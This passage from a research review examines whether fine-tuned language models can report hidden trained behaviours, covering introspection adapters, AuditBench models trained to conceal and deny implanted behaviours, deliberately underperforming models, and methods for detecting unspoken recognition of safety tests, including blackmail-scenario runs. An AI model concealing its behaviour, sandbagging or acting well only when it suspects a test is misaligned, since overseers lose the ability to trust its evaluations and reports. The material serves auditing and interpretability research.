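If it didn't rise, secrecy training might be cancelling the effect. Researchers could check this by adding the same direction to a copy of the model from before that training, if one exists, as it does for the reward-model organism. A rise only in the earlier copy would suggest that the training suppresses the report. If neither copy showed a rise, it would become more likely that the model can't report the goal, though it might still be able to through another direction that nobody has found.

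## Small add-ons that make models describe their trained behaviour

When a model does not report what it has learned, researchers can train it to. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a single low-rank adapter that makes many fine-tuned versions of one model describe their own trained behaviour. An auditor mainly needs to know whether the descriptions are right, but the question of reportability also depends on whether the adapter brought out an ability the model already had or created a new one.

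### One adapter for hundreds of models

The team started from Llama 3.3 70B and made 682 fine-tuned versions, each with a known behaviour. One version mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another always recommended the cheapest home. Each version consists of the original model M plus a small behaviour adapter Δ_i. The team then added the same introspection adapter, A, to all of them and asked questions such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" The target answer was a first-person description of the known behaviour. Training adjusted A to minimise

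loss(A) = −average of log p(description | question),

where p is the probability that M + Δ_i + A gives to the correct description, and the average runs over all the models and questions. M and the behaviour adapters stayed fixed. Since every version gets the same A, the adapter can't contain one fixed answer. Whatever makes the tidal-pool model's description differ from the spelling model's has to come from Δ_i.

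An adapter trained this way often reports behaviours the model doesn't have. To reduce this, the team added a stage of direct preference optimisation, using the 10% of behaviours they had held out of the first stage. They collected the adapter's answers about models with those behaviours, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then trained the adapter to prefer answers that scored at least 7 over answers that scored at least two points lower. The pairs also included true descriptions as preferred answers and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as rejected ones. This stage increased the share of correct descriptions, but the adapter still often invents behaviours, especially for the original Llama, which has no implanted behaviours.

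### Results on AuditBench

The main test used models that resist questioning. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or withholding information from users who might harm animals. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that had the behaviour. The team then trained all the models not to confess. Some only imitated replies with the admissions removed, while others were also penalised for confessing. During testing, the prompt identifies every model as PRISM-4.

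Before this secrecy training, the models trained on documents all confessed often, but most of those trained on conversations did not confess reliably. The two groups may deny their behaviour for different reasons. The document-trained models could already talk about it, if only by repeating what they had read about PRISM-4, so their later denials look like concealment. Many of the conversation-trained models may never have been able to report the behaviour, in which case secrecy training had little to suppress.

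With the introspection adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly in at least one answer. The adapter succeeded on at least 22 of the 28 conversation-trained models, even if all six failures were in that group. It therefore works both on models that had seldom confessed and on models that had confessed freely. Similarly, the toy model's adapter produced identical admissions whether it cancelled a suppressor or built a new route.

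An adapter that invents behaviours can easily get at least one of a hundred answers right by chance. If 2% of its invented claims happened to match a model's real behaviour, a hundred answers would include at least one match 87% of the time. Luck can't explain the results as a whole, because adapters from a related experiment gave correct descriptions in 26% to 41% of answers on average, depending on their training data. But some of the 50 successes could be lucky, so the count should be compared with how often the adapter attributes the same behaviour to models that don't have it.

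AuditBench also includes an automated investigator, a language model that questions the target using one extra tool and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Without an extra tool, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% success with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one percentage point. With that tool, a second model writes the openings of many plain texts, and the target continues them outside the chat format. The tool doesn't ask the target about itself, so an auditor can sometimes learn as much from a model's other writing as from its descriptions of itself.

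### Sixteen biases and no objective

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the open copy of the model that exploits reward-model biases and denies doing so. In answers to 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. One of the 16 had been held out of the copy's training. But the model never reported trying to get high reward-model scores.

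That omission is weak evidence that the objective is missing, because the adapter was trained to name one habit per model, from examples that describe what models do but not why. The reported quirks also need a control. An adapter that invents plausible quirks will match some of the 52 by chance, and the paper doesn't report how many matches the original Llama produces with the same adapter attached.

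The team also tested two models from the AI Security Institute that deliberately underperform. Ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33% of their answers described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which do not underperform in this way. One such answer therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is underperforming. The details were mostly wrong. A typical answer described a password that unlocked correct answers, as in the adapter's training examples, but neither model had one. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter might be responding to some other feature these models share with its training models, and that they had no harmless Llama model for comparison. They had also chosen an adapter whose training included underperforming models because it did better on this test.

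The adapter did better than one might expect on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behave normally, given that its training included nothing similar. Another language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. The questions were in plain text, so the adapter described the behaviour without its trigger being present, though it never mentioned the cipher. In one successful run, the correct guess was that the model follows requests without questioning their ethics, but the top-ranked guess was that it downplays medical emergencies, a false claim the adapter often made.

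### Evidence that the models already had the knowledge

Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter draws out an ability the models already have instead of teaching a new one. Their best evidence comes from much smaller adapters for Qwen3 14B. They trained a single constant vector, added to the activations at layer 20 of 40, in place of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. This multiplied the rate of correct descriptions by 2.38. A rank-1 adapter in one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

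A constant vector is the same for every model, so it can't encode that one model talks about tidal pools and another about French. If adding it makes each model name its own behaviour, the route from behaviour to description must already exist in the model. But a higher rate of correct descriptions doesn't prove that the models are naming their own behaviour. Suppose a model chooses among three replies: "nothing unusual", "I add chocolate" and "I switch to French". The stock reply, "nothing unusual", scores 5 and the others score 0. In a model trained to add chocolate, an existing route raises the chocolate reply to 2. Suppose a constant vector then lowers the stock reply's score by 5.

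| Chocolate-trained model | Says chocolate, before | Says chocolate, after | Says French, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a route to speech | 5% | 79% | 11% |
| Without a route to speech | 0.7% | 33% | 33% |

Correct reports rise in both cases, because the vector makes the model name a behaviour instead of giving the stock reply. Only the gap between how often it names the right behaviour and the wrong one shows that a route exists. Real models choose among far more than two behaviours, which makes chance matches rarer, but the grader accepted any description of the same general type. The 2.38-fold rise also starts from a low base. In a related test, Qwen models without an adapter described their behaviour in under 10% of answers, so the constant vector may still leave most answers wrong.

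The rank-1 result is stronger, because 68.9% of the full effect is too large to come from lucky guesses if the full adapter performs as well here as in the team's other tests. An adapter that reads only one number at each token can do little to translate hundreds of behaviours into words, so the model's own layers probably do most of the translation.

However, none of these Qwen models were trained to keep secrets. The small adapters may have stopped them from giving stock answers, which is different from getting a model to reveal something it was trained to hide. Whether a constant vector would also work on AuditBench models is unknown.

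One-layer adapters worked better as the team moved them from the early layers to the middle, then worse as they moved them later. The team suggests that the adapter switches the model into a mode for describing itself, which must happen before the layers that produce the description. This fits a finding cited in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) that the circuit for detecting injected concepts is at about 70% of a model's depth. But an adapter that built a new route from the behaviour to its description would show the same pattern, because it would have to act after the model had represented the behaviour and while enough layers remained to turn it into a sentence.

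Finally, the team applied the logit lens to a Qwen model trained to add a caution label listing hazards and protective gear to every sentence. Without an adapter, the model did not mention this habit when asked about itself, but words related to it appeared in the middle layers and faded before the last ones. With a rank-1 adapter at layer 20, the words grew stronger and reached the output.

This looks like a suppressed report, but the model may instead have been preparing to perform the habit. The words appeared, among other places, at the full stop ending a sentence, which is where a caution label would go. A behaviour whose trigger is absent would be a better test, because the model would have no reason to prepare for it. The team published this analysis for only one behaviour.

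### Evidence that the adapter adds something

Training an introspection adapter is much like training a probe, so success might reflect what the adapter itself learned, as it did for probes in the random-label experiments. A rank-16 adapter in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model also has far more capacity than those probes.

The method's predecessor shows this ambiguity more clearly. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, point out that adapters simply add to a model's weights, so the order doesn't matter:

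(M + Δ) + A = (M + A) + Δ.

On the left, a fine-tuned model receives an adapter that helps it describe itself. On the right, a trained interpreter, M + A, receives a change to its weights and describes that change. Both sides have the same weights, so the sum gives no reason to prefer either description.

Goel and colleagues trained one adapter on models that bring up a hidden topic after a trigger and another on models fine-tuned on news stories. On Qwen3 4B, the topic adapter's descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy on hidden topics but 1.25 on news stories, and the news adapter similarly failed on hidden topics. Each adapter appears to have learned to read one particular kind of change rather than to have switched on a general ability to describe one's own training, which should have worked on both.

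Shenoy and colleagues got adapters to generalise by using larger models and more varied training data. On Qwen3 14B, the rate of correct descriptions for new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 20.5% with one category of training models to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench models, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10% with five, then levelled off. If the adapter were learning to translate, variety should help, since more examples cover more of the language. But variety could also help an adapter find a general switch instead of one that works only for, say, harmful role-play. Cutting the number of behaviours in each category by 60% did not reduce performance on AuditBench, which is surprising if the adapter has to learn a separate translation for each behaviour.

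Adapters also can't teach a model to report everything it uses. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the three-digit code that triggered each hidden topic. The models use this code to determine when to bring up the topic, but the adapter named it correctly in none of the 100 test cases for each of five base models. The team suggests that recovering an input from the circuit that detects it may be inherently harder than describing what the circuit triggers. An adapter's success is therefore some evidence that the information was already in an accessible form.

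Another experiment makes it less likely that adapters only detect differences from the original model. Shenoy and colleagues started with an AuditBench model, fine-tuned further behaviours into copies of it, and trained an adapter to report only those further behaviours. Every copy also had the AuditBench behaviour, but no target answer mentioned it. With the adapter attached, the starting model still described that behaviour in 8% of answers in one case and 10% in another, up from none without it. When the behaviour was instead added after the adapter's training, the rates were 22% and 26%. The adapter had therefore learned something more general than its own examples, although here too it would help to know how often models without these behaviours report them when the adapter is attached.

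### Adapters made for one model

In July 2026, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested the released introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, seven of which had hidden behaviours. Its success varied widely. With the adapter, a model that inserts French phrases into its English replies described this behaviour in at least one of five attempts at every question. A model that switches entirely to French after a trigger never described its behaviour, and nearly all of its answers gave an invented one instead.

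The first of those models and the only other one on which the adapter had near-perfect results were probably both among its training examples, though the researchers could not confirm this. The adapter's success also depended on how the behaviour was trained in. When the researchers taught the French-phrase behaviour from the same data but with a larger behaviour adapter, the success rate fell from 100% to 10%. An adapter that only released existing knowledge should not depend so heavily on such details, unless they also changed how accessible the knowledge was.

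The paper's own method makes a new adapter for each model. As described earlier, it trains the adapter to align the model's activations with a direction v extracted from the model's training data. The adapter practises on general questions about the model, with a penalty at each chosen layer of

max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)),

where cos(h, v) measures how closely the activation h lines up with v. The penalty disappears once the alignment reaches 0.2. Two further terms keep the answers in ordinary English and discourage the model from performing the behaviour instead of describing it. The training answers never name the behaviour. The table shows what happened on the model that switches to French when the researchers changed one part at a time.

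| Version of the method | Questions with a correct report in English | Answers given in French, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53% | 7 |
| Without the alignment penalty | 16% | 1 |
| Without training on ordinary answers | 0% | 498 |
| Without the term against performing | 19% | 0 |
| Direction replaced by a rotated one | 0% | 0 |

Across all eight models, the method found the behaviour for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. It invented behaviours in 29% of answers, compared with 59% for the adapter. The method needs the model's training data, which an auditor may not have, and an auditor who does have it could read it instead. But the reports sometimes went beyond the data. For example, a model trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions correctly reported a general tendency to say untrue things.

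These results show that the model can turn an active representation of its behaviour into words, but not that it would activate the representation by itself when asked. The adapter forces the activation, and it might equally make a model claim a behaviour it doesn't have. The rotated direction doesn't test that possibility, because it has no meaning to put into words. A stricter control would be to use the direction from a different model, such as one that adds chocolate to recipes, and see whether the French-switching model then says it adds chocolate.

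The researchers tested whether the method merely repeats the training data. They applied it to the French-switching model at five points during the model's training, using the same data each time. The method succeeded on at most 8% of questions before the model had learned to switch, and on more than 50% once it had mostly learned to. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned. However, the direction changes along with the model, so this test doesn't replace the control with a foreign direction.

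They also tried adding the direction to the activations without training an adapter, which is close to the test proposed earlier for a goal found only through behaviour. Stronger steering often made the model answer in French. Even the best settings, with a correction to keep the answers in English, produced a correct report for only 8% of questions, compared with 89% for the trained adapter at its best. In this model, then, the direction that drives the behaviour has only a weak effect on the model's descriptions of it. The trained adapter must have strengthened that effect or added another way for the direction to influence those descriptions.

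### Telling the two readings apart

Shenoy and colleagues do not claim in their full paper that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense, in which a model has access to facts about itself that are not in its training data, but their abstract in the conference listing says that it induces "faithful introspection". MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* requires a causal link between a model's explanations of itself and its internal mechanisms. Researchers could test for such a link by removing the representation that drives a behaviour while the adapted model answers questions about itself. If the model still described the behaviour correctly, the adapter would be relying on something else, such as a trace of how the model was fine-tuned.

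An easier control would use answers that the team already has. Researchers could measure how often each model's descriptions match the behaviours of the other models, then subtract that rate from the rate of correct descriptions. The difference would serve the same purpose as selectivity does for probes. Running the adapter on several harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama would show how much of its output comes from the adapter's own training.

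AuditBench's two groups of models allow a more direct test of concealment. Researchers could train a constant vector on models without secrecy training, then apply it to AuditBench models before and after their secrecy training. If secrecy training only suppresses a report the models could already give, the vector should bring the document-trained models back towards their earlier rate of confession. It should do much less for conversation-trained models that had never confessed, unless they also knew about their behaviour and were only giving stock answers. If only the full adapter worked on this second group, those models could report their behaviour only after training.

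Researchers could also train a model to be honest about unrelated matters and then ask about its hidden behaviour, without teaching it to describe that behaviour. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that GPT-4.1 admitted hidden objectives after being trained to admit factual mistakes. However, the prompt stated those objectives, so the experiment tested whether the model was willing to report them, not whether it could identify objectives it had learned in training.

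## Recognising a test without saying so

The models in the last few sections answered when asked about their behaviour, even if only with a stock phrase or a lie. A model can also hold information that nobody asks about and it never mentions. The best-studied example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers worry about it because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the test and then behave differently in real use.

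When a model denies recognising a test, researchers can ask whether the denial is false and whether the model believes it, but when it stays silent they have no statement to assess. The model may be withholding what it has recognised, or it may have had no reason to mention it. To show that a silent model suspected a test, researchers need a measurement taken while it was working. To show that it could have said so, they need to ask it, or find similar runs in which it does say so. It is harder still to show that the model couldn't report its suspicion, since a model that says nothing unprompted might answer correctly when asked.

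*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines unverbalized evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not cause the model to acknowledge the test in its output. This definition covers both a model that could report what it recognises but doesn't, and a model that cannot put the recognition into words. The paper's model organism is designed to be the first type. It never mentions the test in words, but it adds a meaningless marker to its reply whenever it believes it is in a test, so its recognition must reach the circuits that determine its output.

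Probes can also detect a model's recognition of a test before that recognition has much effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could detect it in all six open models studied, with a best AUROC above 0.7 in each. In successive training checkpoints of one model family, Olmo, the signal was present before any chat training, grew during fine-tuning on example conversations, and then levelled off, while the effect of steering kept growing at every later stage.

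### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question that researchers trained it on. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method that needs no question. They make two extra copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, both copies train to reduce

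loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The model under study doesn't change. The two copies, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, together form a natural language autoencoder.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the team first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries of the passage leading up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, with instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty later kept the verbaliser close to this style. After the first stage, the rebuilt activations typically captured 30–40% of the variance in the originals, and after full training they captured 60–80%.

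One experiment tested whether the verbaliser's text identifies something the model uses. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbaliser's text did. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did when the team added a random vector instead.

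### Suspicion that Claude did not voice

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns from emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test. The verbaliser's text for that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each transcript and generated a text for each. Another language model graded the texts for signs of evaluation awareness, and the team counted a transcript as aware if the grader flagged any of the 50. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of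 programming problems), and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. Claude never voiced any suspicion in the destructive-action test. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test.

These percentages depend heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If flags occurred independently, the grader would need to flag only 0.6% of individual texts to produce a rate of 26%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mark 5% of transcripts as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, but that sample is too small to reveal such rare errors. The low rate in ordinary conversations is more reassuring. Also, some of the flagged texts only named the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". Claude could recognise a familiar format without concluding that someone was testing it.

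Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is in a test, so the team changed conditions that should affect that belief. Besides comparing evaluations with ordinary use, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. They also built a steering vector by contrasting a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched control. Adding the vector raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

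Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these results show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. A state that represented artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Adding the steering vector doesn't answer the objection, because it puts the idea of testing into the activations, where a good verbaliser should find it whatever was there before. Subtracting the vector lowered the rate, which is more informative because it shows that the original texts depended on something along that direction.

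The method also missed suspicion on the blackmail test, where Claude voiced it more often than the verbaliser's texts showed it. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long reply explains part of the gap, but even the texts for tokens right next to where Claude voiced suspicion showed no sign of it. If the texts show no suspicion, that is therefore only weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

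Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They preferred the autoencoder because a question could prompt the model to put clues together for the first time, and because the model might answer dishonestly. Those are good reasons if the aim is to learn what Claude represented while it was working. But asking would test whether the unchanged model can report that it is in an evaluation, which the autoencoder does not test.

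### Reading a hidden motivation

The team also tried the method on the Claude 3.5 Haiku variant trained to please reward models and deny doing so. An automated investigator could talk to the model and read the verbaliser's texts, but had no access to the training data. According to Anthropic's summary, the investigator uncovered the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found texts describing this as a known reward-model bias.

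This goes further than the original audit, in which every successful team found the answer in the training documents. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbaliser from the reward-model organism itself, so its weights already held what the organism had learned from those documents. They acknowledge this. An activation might carry only "chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong", and the verbaliser might add the rest from its own weights. Running the same verbaliser on activations from the original Haiku, which lacks the objective, would show how often it mentions reward models anyway.

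The standard of success also matters. An investigator won by showing that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. But the model already described those biases when asked about the fictional study, and denied only that they explained its own behaviour. The autoencoder helped in practice because the investigator didn't need to know what to ask.

### Asking questions of an activation

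Activation oracles, mentioned earlier as a check on lie detectors, avoid the problem of the verbaliser's memory. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations from another run. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

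h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In each one, it answers a question about instructions in the other run's prompt, gives a yes/no classification of a text, or predicts the words just before or after the activation.

The team trained each oracle on activations from an original model and then used it on fine-tuned versions of that model. The oracle's training had not included the fine-tuned versions' secrets, so it could not have memorised them. One set of fine-tuned models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

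Oracles have a different weakness: the question can suggest an answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think this is a test?" is therefore weaker evidence than a verbaliser's unprompted mention of a test.

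### Whether the first copy could have said it

A verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it reads but is then trained to describe activations, so the original model may not have been able to say what the verbaliser says. The verbaliser comes closest to demonstrating the weakest sense of reportability, in which a model can report something only after training. It also has more layers to work with. The Opus activations came from about two-thirds of the way through the model, so only the last third of Opus's layers could read them. The verbaliser receives the same activations at an early layer, so nearly all its layers can help interpret them.

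Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They then asked the same questions but replaced each document with a verbaliser's descriptions of Qwen's activations as it read the document. Under almost all of 32 wordings, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the documents. Its activations therefore seem to hold information about the writer that it can't fully use when asked. Other wordings might have narrowed the gap, but a verbaliser's text clearly can contain more than the original model reports.

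A trained reader can also miss a fact that the model itself can report. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave oracles the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked open-ended questions directly, the fine-tuned models gave the right fact over 80% of the time, while the oracles for the open models did so about 14% of the time. A trained reader's success or failure therefore doesn't show whether a model could report something.

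An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives better evidence about unspoken suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to transcripts on which the autoencoder had also been used. The lens shows which words an activation disposes the model itself to say. They scored each position by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. This score separated the 198 positions where the verbaliser's text showed unspoken suspicion from 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853. So where the verbaliser's text showed suspicion, Opus 4.6 usually had related words in a form that its own later layers could turn into output.

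The agreement between the two methods is limited evidence that the model recognises a test, because both might be responding to scenarios that look invented. "Fictional" could also describe an email's content without implying that anyone is testing the model. But inferences by an extra-capable reader can't explain the lens result, because the lens has no language model of its own.

### Invented details and missing causes

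Verbalisers often make things up. In one case, a verbaliser named a specific chronicle of Korean history when the passage was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. However, they could check only claims about the input, and a claim such as "the model suspects a test" cannot be checked against a passage.

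Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to the loss. The reconstructor needs a text that identifies the activation it has to rebuild, and a false description can do that as well as a true one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

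The two copies can even come to rely on falsehoods. In artificial tests where the truth was known exactly, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. That is evidence against codes hidden in word choice or punctuation, but it doesn't rule out a false claim that serves as a code, because the claim would survive translation.

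Researchers are trying to change how the verbaliser is trained. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train it on how well its text predicts the whole range of activations the text could describe, instead of a single one, and report that this limits the growth of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims directly. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague and hedged, so they used the reward only in a short final stage.

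An accurate text may not reveal whether its content affected what the model did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Autoencoders, oracles and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The verbaliser's texts usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

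In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood found the same gap when putting pressure on two small open models. In one condition, the prompt said that most people had chosen a certain answer to a survey question. A simple classifier could predict from the verbaliser's text which answer Qwen gave, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but could barely predict whether the pressure had changed that answer (0.577). A probe on the same activations reached 0.859 on the second task, so the activations contained information that the text left out. Similarly, a text containing "this is a test" doesn't show that the model would have acted differently if it had taken the situation as real.

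### Removing the recognition

Only an intervention can show that, and the J-space study includes one. Gurnee and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six versions of the blackmail scenario, 30 times each. They then repeated the runs after removing the J-lens vectors for about 30 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the middle layers.

| | Unmodified | Test-related vectors removed |
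|---|---|---|
| Says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Sonnet both used this content and could report it. In most of the unmodified runs, Sonnet's output identified the test without anyone asking, which meets the strictest standard of reportability. Removing the same content also changed Sonnet's behaviour. If the removal had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the modified half of the runs would be about 1 in 10,000, although repeated runs of six prompts are not fully independent. Sonnet still refused on ethical grounds in most of the modified runs, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

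The comparison was with unmodified runs, so removing a similar number of unrelated word vectors would be a useful control for general damage to the model. Another result makes such damage a less likely explanation for why the model said less often that it was being tested. When the team suppressed a single sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed to detect fabricated content, Sonnet called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

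Sonnet may have recognised the test in at least some of the runs where it didn't say so. In about 52 of the 180 unmodified runs, it never said that the scenario was a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of them. If it had failed to recognise the test in those runs, it should have attempted blackmail about as often as in the modified runs, where the rate was 7%. At that rate, the chance of no attempts in 52 runs is about 2%. This calculation assumes that the removal had no other effect on blackmail and that the 52 runs were spread evenly across the six prompts.

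Opus 4.6 never voiced suspicion in the destructive-coding test, and the verbaliser's texts can't supply either half of this evidence for that test. Researchers could get the first half by asking Opus, at the end of each transcript, whether it had been in an evaluation. If the self-report logit were higher for transcripts whose texts were flagged than for other transcripts from the same test, the suspicion would probably be in a form that Opus could report. For the second half, they could remove the test-related vectors and count how often Opus deleted files it should have left alone.
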